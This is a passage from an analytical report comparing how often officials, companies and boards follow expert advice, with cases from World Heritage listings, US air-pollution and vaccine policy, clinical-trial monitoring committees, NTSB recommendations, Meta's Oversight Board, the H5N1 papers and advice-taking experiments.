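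Members also protect one another from unwelcome listings. The Committee keeps a separate list of World Heritage sites in danger, which experts see as a way to get help for a threatened site but many governments see as a punishment. WWF counted 14 occasions in five years on which the Committee prevented a site from being listed as in danger or considered for listing. Whether it is being generous about a site's quality or resisting a warning, the Committee gives the country that has the site what it wants.

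WWF campaigns for stronger protection of natural sites, so it has an interest in showing that politics overrides science. The rate also depends on how a researcher counts decisions between listing and rejection. The Committee can list a site, ask for more information, defer the nomination for substantial revision, or reject it. If the experts recommend a deferral and the Committee only asks for more information, the site stays off the List for now, but the decision is more lenient than the advice. Four possible outcomes leave more room for disagreement than an FDA vote for or against approval.

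In *Committee decisions impact on the World Heritage List*, Zunjic compares expert recommendations with committee decisions from 2010 to 2019 to find departures from the treaty's stated principles, and worries that these departures could damage its credibility. However, the treaty gives governments the final decision, and the committee would serve little purpose if it always adopted the expert evaluations.

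### European medicines

The European Commission authorises many medicines for the whole EU after the European Medicines Agency has assessed them. There is no good count of how often it follows the agency, but departures are rare enough to make news. In *Deadly prices*, Miñano (2024) described the Commission as following the agency's recommendations religiously until it declined to accept one against authorising Aplidin, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The Commission ordered a new examination because of concerns about the impartiality of the agency's review.

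In another case the Commission was stricter than its advisers. It refused a French company's drug for a rare disease although the agency's scientific committee and a committee of member states had both supported approval, according to Citeline's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug amid claims of "favouritism"*. Two cases are too few to show whether the Commission is usually stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it disagrees with them, but they show that it can refuse their advice and that its usual agreement is voluntary.

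Under the 2004 EU regulation that governs these authorisations, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation whenever its draft decision differs from the agency's opinion.

### The duty to explain in American air pollution law

Congress put a similar requirement in the Clean Air Act, and American courts have tested it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common air pollutants. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of seven outside experts, reviews the limits and recommends changes. When the EPA proposes a limit, section 307(d) of the Act requires it to summarise the committee's recommendations and explain any important differences from them. States, companies and health groups can then challenge the final limit and the EPA's explanation in court.

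In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why 15 would protect public health, including the health of children and other vulnerable people. The court sent the limit back to the EPA for reconsideration but left it in force in the meantime, and it did not order the agency to adopt the committee's recommendation.

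The same court was more lenient with the EPA in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). The committee had recommended an ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, but in 2008 the agency chose 0.075. The court upheld this limit because the committee had not made clear how much of its recommendation was a scientific finding and how much was a judgment about how large the safety margin should be. Congress left that judgment to the head of the EPA. If the committee had concluded from the science that ozone was likely to cause harm at 0.070, the agency would have needed a much stronger justification. The court sent back a second ozone limit, meant to protect crops and other vegetation, because the EPA had not said how much protection was needed.

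Under the two rulings, an official must give a stronger explanation for rejecting advisers' findings than for rejecting their preferences. The official can reject "we recommend 0.070" by weighing the risks differently, but needs evidence to reject "people with asthma will be harmed at 0.075". Advisers who want their recommendation to constrain a decision should therefore state their findings plainly and separately from their preferences.

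It is less clear whether the duty changes decisions. The best evidence that it does is the particle limit. After losing in court in 2009, the EPA lowered that limit to 12 in 2012, below the range the committee had recommended six years earlier. But a new administration had taken office a month before the ruling, and new health studies had appeared by 2012. Under the same president, the EPA also lowered the ozone limit to 0.070 in 2015, although it had won in court on that limit and no court had made it reconsider. The 2009 ruling may have hastened the change in the particle limit, but it probably wasn't the only cause.

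A duty to explain departures from expert advice might have more effect before a decision than after it. Officials who know they will have to defend a departure in court may decide to follow the advice instead. Lawsuits can't show how often this happens, because nobody sues over a departure that an agency considered and abandoned.

The duty to explain departures from advice also gives officials a reason to prefer advisers who agree with them. In 2020 the EPA kept the particle limit at 12, as most members of its committee had advised. The next administration dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and appointed a new one. Most of the new members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9. The agency followed its committee's majority both times, so it never had to explain a departure. Newer research could account for some of the difference in the recommendations, but the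 change of members makes it hard to know how much.

### Replacing the vaccine advisers

The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. The Surgeon General set it up in 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)*. The CDC director decides whether to adopt each recommendation. The CDC typically adopts them, as Advisory Board (2025) noted, although there is no good historical count of how often.

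ACIP's advice has legal consequences that an FDA committee's vote lacks. Once the CDC adopts an ACIP recommendation, private insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to patients. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must also cover vaccines the committee recommends, and a federal programme buys children's vaccines from a list the committee sets.

On May 27, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women, without consulting the agency's vaccine advisory committee. On June 9 he dismissed all 17 of the committee's members, and two days later he appointed the first replacements. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, describes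 what followed.

The lawsuit challenged three of the new committee's votes:

- In June 2025 it recommended ending the use of thimerosal, a preservative, in flu vaccines.
- In September it recommended that Covid vaccination become an individual decision made with a health care provider, instead of a routine one.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination of newborns to individual decisions when the mother tests negative.

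The CDC's vaccine schedules changed to match all three. The follow rate for these votes is therefore 100 percent.

A high follow rate was also normal under the old committee, whose members had come through what Judge Brian Murphy called rigorous screening. In 2025 the CDC was agreeing with people whom the health secretary had chosen within a few months, so a high rate no longer means the same thing. Suppose a secretary wants ten changes to the vaccine schedule and the existing advisers would support only two. If the secretary makes all ten anyway, the follow rate is 20 percent. If the secretary first replaces the advisers with people who support all ten, the rate is 100 percent, even though the resulting schedule is the same.

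The government argued that the new members had advanced degrees and varied clinical and research experience. Murphy found that only six of the 15 appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, even on a generous reading. In September the new members split 6–6 on whether to recommend requiring prescriptions for Covid vaccines, and Advisory Board reported that the chair broke the tie by voting no. The split shows some independence among the members, but not what the dismissed committee would have recommended.

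One way to find out would be to compare the CDC's decisions with advice from experts the government did not appoint, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, which publishes its own vaccine schedule. The academy is not neutral, since it led the lawsuit, but the secretary does not choose its members.

In January 2026 the CDC made its largest change, cutting the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. Even the new committee did not vote on this decision, so a follow rate does not include it. The CDC's acting director relied on recommendations from the heads of the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, all of whom worked under Kennedy. The government's supporting assessment cited the committee's votes on Covid and hepatitis B, but the committee had no part in the other changes.

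### What the courts did

Murphy ruled on March 16, 2026, that the medical groups were likely to win on the main points. He blocked 13 of the new members from serving and suspended the three votes and the January changes. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced for its work, and he found that the new committee's probably was not.

Murphy gave two reasons for suspending the January changes. First, Congress had tied insurance coverage and other benefits to the committee's recommendations, so the CDC had to at least consider them before changing the schedule. Second, regardless of that requirement, the agency had abandoned a decades-old practice and given no reason except a presidential memorandum. Murphy accepted that some circumstances might justify bypassing the committee, but the government had not described any.

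This second reason comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies generally and requires them to have reasonable explanations for what they do. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain why it disagrees with its advisers, and Murphy's ruling would also require an agency to explain why it stopped seeking their advice.

The government's lawyers took a much broader view of official discretion, arguing that courts could not review the CDC's vaccine recommendations. One of the lawyers agreed that this would be true even if the secretary recommended a shot that gave people measles.

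The government appealed only the block on the 13 members, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* after a hearing on October 6. It did not appeal the rulings on the votes and the January schedule, although Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained on its behalf, in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The case is better evidence that procedural duties can change decisions than the air pollution rulings are, because the CDC had to give up a policy it had already announced, with no change of administration in between. The effect may not last, since the CDC could consult a lawful committee and make the same changes again with a fuller explanation.

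The block on members is less secure. At the hearing, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why the law authorised or justified it. The block has also left the country without a functioning vaccine advisory committee. By the time of the hearing, the committee had not met since the ruling, had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third in late October. In July, the CDC website still listed Kirk Milhoan, one of the 13 blocked members, as chair.

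### Comparing the systems

The table gives the published counts, with the FDA's for comparison. It leaves out the European Commission's drug decisions and the EPA's air pollution limits, because neither has a usable count.

| Adviser | Decision-maker | Decisions counted | Follow rate | Usual departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICES | EU fisheries ministers | 11 stocks, 1987–2011 | 32% | Higher catch limit |
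| ICES | EU fisheries ministers | About 1,500 limits, 2001–2015 | About 30% | Higher catch limit |
| ICES | EU fisheries ministers | 120 limits for 2019 | 54% | Higher catch limit |
| ICES | UK and its negotiating partners | 79 limits for 2026 | 39% | Limit too high, or repeated overfishing |
| IUCN and the monuments council | World Heritage Committee | Natural and mixed nominations since 2014 | 54% | Listing against advice |
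| ACIP after its replacement | CDC | Three challenged votes in 2025 | 100% | None |
| FDA drug committees | FDA | 298 votes, 2010–2021 | 88% | Approval after a no vote |

Decision-makers seem less likely to follow advice that would cause losses, especially for people they represent. A fisheries minister who follows ICES advice may have to reduce the income of fishermen at home. The countries on the World Heritage Committee nominate sites themselves and may need one another's support later. When the FDA refuses a drug, most of the financial loss falls on a company the agency does not represent. Of these three decision-makers, the FDA follows its advisers most often, as this explanation predicts. The catch limits of Spain and Portugal also fit the explanation, but ministers who ignored the advice would have produced the same pattern.

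Publishing advice is not enough to get decision-makers to follow it. ICES publishes its recommendations, and ministers have exceeded most of them for decades. It might matter more whether the public can see who rejected the advice. EU ministers negotiate in private, so voters can compare the final limit with the scientific advice but cannot easily tell which country pushed for a higher limit. Britain's yearly scoring offers a rough before-and-after test. The first official report appeared in 2022, when 27 limits passed. The number rose to 36 by 2024 and fell to 31 in 2026. Any effect of publication was too small or too brief to separate from changes in the stocks and the advice.

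The table cannot show whether a duty to explain disagreement makes decision-makers follow advice more often, because the two systems with the clearest duty, European medicines and American air pollution, have no count of how often they do. The European Commission agrees with its medicines agency almost automatically, as we would expect if the duty worked. But the Commission also has few scientists of its own to challenge the agency's, which could produce the same agreement without any duty.

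A more basic weakness of these comparisons is that the table really contains only four systems, because the several fisheries counts describe closely related negotiations over the same kind of advice. The figure for one of the four is based on just three votes. The four systems differ in cost, publicity, legal rules and the type of question, and no statistical method could separate those causes with so few cases.

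The rates also count agreement differently. A catch limit one tonne above the advice counts as a departure, while an FDA approval can count as agreement even if it covers a narrower group of patients than the committee intended. If researchers treated any catch limit within 10 percent of the advice as agreement, the EU's follow rate could only rise, perhaps by a lot in recent years. An 88 percent rate for drugs and a 30 percent rate for fish therefore do not mean that the FDA is about three times as willing as the EU to follow advice.

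Comparisons within one advisory system are more informative than comparisons between systems because the question and the scoring stay the same. The gap in Britain's results for the two types of ICES advice, 47 versus 15 percent, is more useful than the gap between Britain and the FDA, although cost and the quality of the evidence could both explain the British gap. Researchers could learn more by measuring what share of each advised cut ministers adopted, separately for small and large cuts, and checking whether that share changed after Britain began publishing its scores.

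## Reviews in which the reviewed party makes the decision

The FDA decides whether to follow its advisers, but while a drug is still in trials, the company developing it also receives expert advice and decides what to do with that advice. Sometimes the advice is to abandon a product the company has spent years on. AI developers, too, usually decide how to respond when outside evaluators test their models.

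### Data monitoring committees

A clinical trial's sponsor is the company or public body responsible for it. In many large trials, the sponsor appoints a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no other role in the trial, to examine the results as they accumulate. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA requires a committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but its 2006 guidance recommends one for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness.

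The committee and sponsor normally agree on a charter before anyone looks at results. It sets out who the members are, how often they meet, how they reach a recommendation and who may see which data. In a blinded trial, patients, their doctors and the sponsor do not know who is getting the treatment. A separate statistician prepares a report comparing the groups, and the committee discusses it in a closed session without the sponsor. The sponsor's staff can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, where they see only combined figures.

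The charter or the trial's protocol usually also sets statistical limits for stopping early. Each extra look at the data makes an impressive result more likely to appear by chance, so the early limits are strict. Under one common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial with one look halfway through and another at the end would stop early for benefit only if the p-value fell below about 0.005. At the end, the p-value would need to be below about 0.048 for the result to count as statistically significant. Members can depart from these limits, for example if an unexpected side effect appears.

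The committee normally gives the sponsor its recommendation without the results behind it, so the sponsor, unusually for a decision-maker, knows less than its advisers. To check advice to stop the trial, the sponsor would have to look at the unblinded data. Once its staff know which group is doing better, regulators may no longer trust the rest of the trial.

Refusing advice to stop a trial for safety also carries regulatory and legal risks. Under FDA regulations, a sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the trial within five working days. In its guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to report safety recommendations to the agency and to the ethics boards that approved the trial, and it can halt the trial on its own authority. If the sponsor continued and a patient was harmed, the committee's warning would be damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

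There is no good count of how often sponsors follow committees' recommendations, because these are usually confidential. A high rate would be little evidence of the committees' influence anyway, since they mostly recommend continuing the trial unchanged, which sponsors would usually do without reading the advice.

Sponsors are much freer to stop a trial than to continue one against advice. Pharmacia ended CONVINCE, a trial of the blood pressure drug verapamil in more than 16,000 people, two years early for commercial reasons and before unblinding the results. Patients had accepted the trial's risks, and stopping early meant it could not properly answer its question, but no safety rule required the company to finish it.

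On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79 percent effective in its American trial. The trial's monitoring committee, which had seen later data, complained in a letter to the company and its government partners that the announcement relied on outdated and potentially misleading information. The Washington Post obtained the letter and reported that the committee put the efficacy between 69 and 74 percent. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a partner in the trial, made the complaint public within a day, and AstraZeneca released a figure of 76 percent later that week. The dispute was about what to tell the public, and the committee could not correct the company by itself. Its letter might have stayed private if the government had not been involved.

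### Transport safety recommendations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot order changes, but it sends recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident, including airlines, manufacturers and states, and often to the regulator responsible for supervising them.

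Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in writing. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give a timetable for adoption or reasons for refusal. Private companies don't have to reply, although the NTSB asks them to do so within the same period.

NTSB staff assess the replies and draft a classification for the Board's members to approve. A recommendation stays open while the recipient is working on it, or while the NTSB still hopes to change the recipient's mind. The NTSB closes it as acceptable only after the recipient has done what was asked or something the NTSB considers equally good. Of the eight recommendations in ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* (2019), one closed with an acceptable alternative and another because the recipient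 had done more than the NTSB asked. If the recipient makes clear that it will not act, the NTSB closes the recommendation as unacceptable.

According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency closed 113 recommendations as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, a follow rate of 90 percent. Those totals count a recommendation once for each organisation that received it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page counts each recommendation only once and lists 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, or 88 percent. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reports that the agency claimed a long-run success rate of almost 82 percent when it had issued about 12,100 recommendations. The agency has now issued more than 15,800.

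These rates leave out recommendations that a recipient is resisting but the NTSB has not given up on. Among the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard, there were 197 of these at the end of 2025, as the NTSB table for those recipients shows:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Still open with an unacceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
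| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other transport agencies | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| All | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The highway safety agency has a follow rate of 100 percent if we count only closed recommendations, even though the NTSB was dissatisfied with its response to 62 others. The railroad agency also scores 100 percent, but *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported a journalism centre's analysis that found it had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, or 6 percent. The 197 had built up over many years, so adding them to a single year's closures would not give a proper rate either. The best measure would track every recommendation from the year the NTSB issued it and record how many the recipients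 had carried out after one, five and ten years.

Recipients outside these agencies, such as companies and states, had 77 acceptable closures and five unacceptable ones. That is an acceptable rate of 94 percent, compared with 84 percent for the agencies. Companies may be more willing to act, but the NTSB also tends to ask different things of them. An airline can often change its own procedures, while a regulator may have to write a rule for a whole industry and defend its cost.

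Sometimes the recipient disagrees. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to define "aerial photography" in its regulations, because it feared that operators were using an exception for such flights to avoid stricter rules. The FAA replied that its existing guidance let it judge a wide variety of activities and that its data supported this approach. The NTSB did not think guidance was an adequate substitute, and in 2025 it closed the recommendation as unacceptable. The NTSB decides what counts as compliance, so an agency can be recorded as refusing even when it has found a reasonable alternative. InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had closed as unacceptable or had been replaced by a new one after another crash.

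Adoption can take decades. After a 1969 train collision in Darien, Connecticut, the NTSB began calling for automatic controls that could stop a train before it hit another. Congress required the technology, now known as positive train control, in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. The railways finished installing it in December 2020. Even a small request can take time to fulfill. In October 2021, an underwater pipeline that had been struck by a ship's anchor leaked oil off California. The NTSB investigated and asked the pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator did so in March 2025, although the investigation took up part of that time.

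Decision-makers can act much faster on urgent advice about a narrow problem. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March, the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the surrounding airspace, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB issued another 50 recommendations when it finished its investigation in January 2026. Six months later, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

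Some changes happen without a formal recommendation. After a train hit the post at the end of its track near Philadelphia in May 2025, the transit agency worked with investigators and cut the speed limit on the approach to stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles an hour. The NTSB counts this as a "safety action", one of 356 in 2025. No follow rate includes it, although the investigators may have had more influence here than in many cases that are included. The crash itself also gave the agency an obvious reason to act.

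The pressure to accept a recommendation depends on who receives it. A company knows that its regulator could turn the recommendation into a rule, and that another accident of the same kind would bring reporters back to the NTSB's earlier report. Federal law limits the pressure from lawsuits by keeping the Board's accident reports out of evidence in claims for damages, though injured people can use other evidence that a company knew about a hazard. A regulator has no regulator above it. If it refuses, it has to explain itself in writing and may face questions from Congress, but the 197 open recommendations suggest that agencies can put up with this for years.

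### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions on individual posts. The Board's rulings on those posts bind the company, but its recommendations about Meta's general rules do not. Meta has promised to respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days.

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech that he streamed on Facebook, and Meta left the video up. The Oversight Board issued a binding ruling that Meta must remove it and a non-binding recommendation to suspend his Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him, according to Engadget's *Meta declines Oversight Board recommendation to suspend Cambodia’s former Prime Minister*. The company argued that the situation was not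 a crisis under its rules because political violence and repression were not much worse than usual for Cambodia, VOA Khmer reported in *Meta’s Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as ‘Failure’ to Deter Violence*.

The binding rule probably explains part of the difference, since Meta had at first declined to take the video down. But removing one video was also a much smaller step than suspending a head of government. To separate the two explanations, the Board would have to issue binding and non-binding decisions that were about equally burdensome for Meta.

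The Board's Implementation Committee, made up of Board members, judges whether Meta has carried out the advice. It uses both public information and internal Meta data, according to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives this position on August 18, 2025:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
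| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done the work or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Based on the same report, Meta's follow rate could be put at 19 percent, or 34 percent counting partial implementation. The Board's headline figure was 74 percent, which also includes unfinished work and work that Meta says it had already done. (Together these categories come to 77 percent in the table, so the headline may use a different date.) In May 2026 the Board's co-chair, Mansour, wrote in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta had implemented 75 percent "in full or in part", which seems far too high unless it also includes work in progress.

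Meta prefers an even broader measure. It had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the share that it had committed to implementing, or to exploring whether it could implement, at 80 percent. A feasibility study may end in a refusal, and Mansour complained that a few had lasted more than two years.

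Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), the company's public register, lists Meta's commitment on each recommendation separately from its progress. Meta replied to 24 recommendations between January and August 7, 2026. It refused two outright, promised to carry out four in full and 11 in part, and was studying three. It said it was already doing what the Board recommended in the other four. By August it had marked three as complete, including just one that it had accepted in full.

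Meta also decides for itself which recommendations count as "complete", and it can apply the label to advice it has only partly followed. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spreads on social media, the Board recommended giving CrowdTangle's former users access to the new tool within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75 percent had received access in time. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, and pointed to its improved application process. It then marked the recommendation as complete, although it had not met the Board's test.

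The Oversight Board cannot always check whether Meta has followed its recommendations, because Meta holds most of the data and does not always provide it, as Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* reported. For one recommendation, the Board's staff searched public posts instead. Meta had been removing a great many posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people it classed as dangerous, and the Board persuaded it to allow more of them. The staff found 19.5 percent more widely viewed posts containing the word each day after the change. This is useful evidence that Meta acted, but the staff compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, when the war in Lebanon and the fall of the Syrian government may also have led people to use the word more.

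Meta recently refused the Board's recommendation to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. This was one of seven recommendations the Board made in March 2026, after a case about a fabricated video of an attack on Israel. Meta replied 59 days later. It accepted three of the others in part, agreed to study two and said it was already following the remaining one. Mansour called the refusal "a missed opportunity for structural clarity". Meta had adopted an earlier recommendation to label AI-generated content, and users viewed labelled content on Facebook more than 360 million times over 29 days in October 2024. The company appears more willing to add a feature than to reorganise its rules, though one case is not enough to establish this.

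Outright refusals are also rare when Meta hires its reviewers. A human rights review it commissioned of its conduct in Israel and Palestine made 21 recommendations. In 2022, Meta committed to 10 in full and four in part, promised to study six and declined one (Meta, 2025). A company can avoid much criticism by studying a recommendation or adopting part of it, so the number of outright refusals is a poor measure of how much advice it rejects.

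The Board also advises Meta before some products launch. Meta asked which countries it should leave out when it expands Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts, beyond the United States. On March 26, 2026, the Board advised against introducing the feature where it could create certain harms until Meta had shown it could reduce them. Meta's response, *Community Notes PAO* (2026), is dated June 5, 71 days later and past the 60-day deadline. Meta accepted the recommendation in part, promising to consider the Board's criteria and to report on them as the expansion develops. The Board will count the advice as implemented when it gets the first report on how Meta has weighed those criteria, so Meta could meet this condition and still launch in a country the Board thinks unsuitable.

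Meta also decides when to ask the Board for advice. It changed its rules on hateful conduct on January 7, 2025, and the Board afterwards recommended that it examine how the changes might affect the rights of LGBTQIA+ people. More than a year after its first reply, Meta still said in its register that it was assessing whether this was feasible.

Meta mainly risks bad publicity when it refuses the Board, which cannot fine Meta or report it to a regulator with power to enforce the advice. The Board also depends on Meta for money, although a trust holds the funds. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported the latest extension in May. Legislation has sometimes been a stronger influence. The Board asked Meta to publish figures on account restrictions by region and country. Meta marked this request as complete, citing reports it publishes under the European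 Union's Digital Services Act. The figures in those reports cover EU member states, and users elsewhere did not get the same breakdown. The Board asked for the information first, but the law may be the reason Meta published it.

### The H5N1 flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

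Neither the board nor the government ordered the journals to comply. The researchers reluctantly agreed to prepare shortened versions, and both journals held the papers back. *Science* said its response would depend heavily on whether the government had a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, and the pause lasted a year.

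The government struggled to find a way to share the details with some scientists while keeping them from everyone else. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had by then made clear that ferrets did not die after catching the virus through the air, and the board also gave weight to the argument that the results could help countries watch for dangerous mutations. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

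A follow rate would be a poor measure of this case. In February 2012 the journals were following the board's advice to withhold the details, but by July the details were public. The rule Daval and colleagues used for repeat votes at the FDA would exclude the board's first recommendation and count the second as agreement, even though the board had moved to the position the researchers held from the start. The first recommendation still delayed publication by several months, gave the researchers a reason to clarify their papers and probably helped bring about the pause.

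The board's reversal may not have been entirely independent. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained to the National Institutes of Health that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. The board had also seen a good deal of new evidence since December, so the evidence and the agenda could both have contributed.

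In the first few months, professional norms seem to have been the main reason researchers and editors followed the board's advice. Flu researchers depend on public trust and government grants, and an editor who published the details against that advice would have faced blame if someone misused them. The Dutch government had a stronger means of control. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He objected but applied for one, and received it in April 2012.

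## What experiments and formal models say about taking advice

None of the records described so far shows what the decision-maker would have done without the advice. Psychologists can find this out in a laboratory by asking people for a decision before giving them any advice.

### The judge–advisor experiment

Most laboratory research on advice uses the judge–advisor experiment, in which the "judge" is simply the participant who has to give the answer. The judge estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate of the same quantity, and then gives a final estimate. The researcher calculates how far the judge moved:

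weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, one who moves halfway toward it gives it 0.5, and one who adopts it completely gives it 1.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives a sample question about the year the Suez Canal opened. The judge's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. If the judge settles on 1885, the weight is

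(1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75 = 0.27

The canal opened in 1869, so the advice cut the judge's error from 36 years to 16. Averaging the two original estimates would have cut it to less than two years, because one was too late and the other too early. If both had been too late, the average would have been more accurate than the worse estimate but less accurate than the better one.

Yaniv asked 30 undergraduates to date 15 historical events and paid a small bonus for accurate final answers. A computer drew the advice at random from other students' estimates. The mean weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants had an average below 0.5. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so the participants gave the advice too little weight. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

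The students still benefited from the advice, and considering it at all mattered much more than giving it the right weight. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Giving the advice 0.17 more weight every time would have reduced their errors by only another 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

Students who knew more history gave advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33), as they should. In a second study, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's first estimate. The better-informed students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. The less-informed students showed no such pattern. This could be a problem for expert review, because a warning is most useful when it contradicts what a knowledgeable decision-maker already believes.

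Yaniv attributes the low weight people give advice to their knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not for an adviser's. If this is correct, institutions may give advice more weight than students in experiments do, since an FDA committee spends a day discussing its reasons in public, while the students see only a number.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. Participants again favoured their own opinions. They formed views of advisers quickly, and advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. An outside expert might therefore lose more influence from a false alarm than they would gain from a correct warning.

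### What the meta-analyses add

In *Advice taking and decision-making*, Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the early experiments and grouped the influences on advice taking by whether they came from the people involved, the way those people interact, or the task. They suggested combining the results statistically once there were enough studies.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Leon, Ebner and colleagues, 2023) pooled 346 results from 129 samples, covering 17,296 people. The average weight on advice was 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). It was 0.48 when the researchers' description of the adviser suggested high quality, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested low quality. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so participants treated an adviser they knew nothing about much like a bad one. The actual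 accuracy of the advice did not independently predict how much weight participants gave it.

The true average may be lower than 0.39. The pattern of results suggests that some studies that found low weights were never published. Researchers also usually record a weight of zero when a judge moves away from the advice, which raises the average.

When participants had no information about the adviser's quality, they gave advice an average weight of 0.55 on uncertain or subjective questions, such as the future price of a stock, and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. Judging whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks is more like forecasting a stock price, so decision-makers may give advice on it more weight than the overall average suggests.

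An average of 0.39 could mean that everyone moves 39 percent of the way to the advice, or that 39 percent of people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined this in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, using more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and complete adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied a great deal, and in some, people rejected the advice more often than they compromised.

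### Why a weight is not a follow rate

An official who compromises between their own opinion and the experts' must still either approve a drug or reject it. Suppose the official approves any drug that seems at least 50 percent likely to do more good than harm, and gives the experts' advice a weight of 0.39.

For one drug, the official starts at 70 percent and the experts say 40. The official's new estimate is

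70 − 0.39 × (70 − 40) = 58 percent

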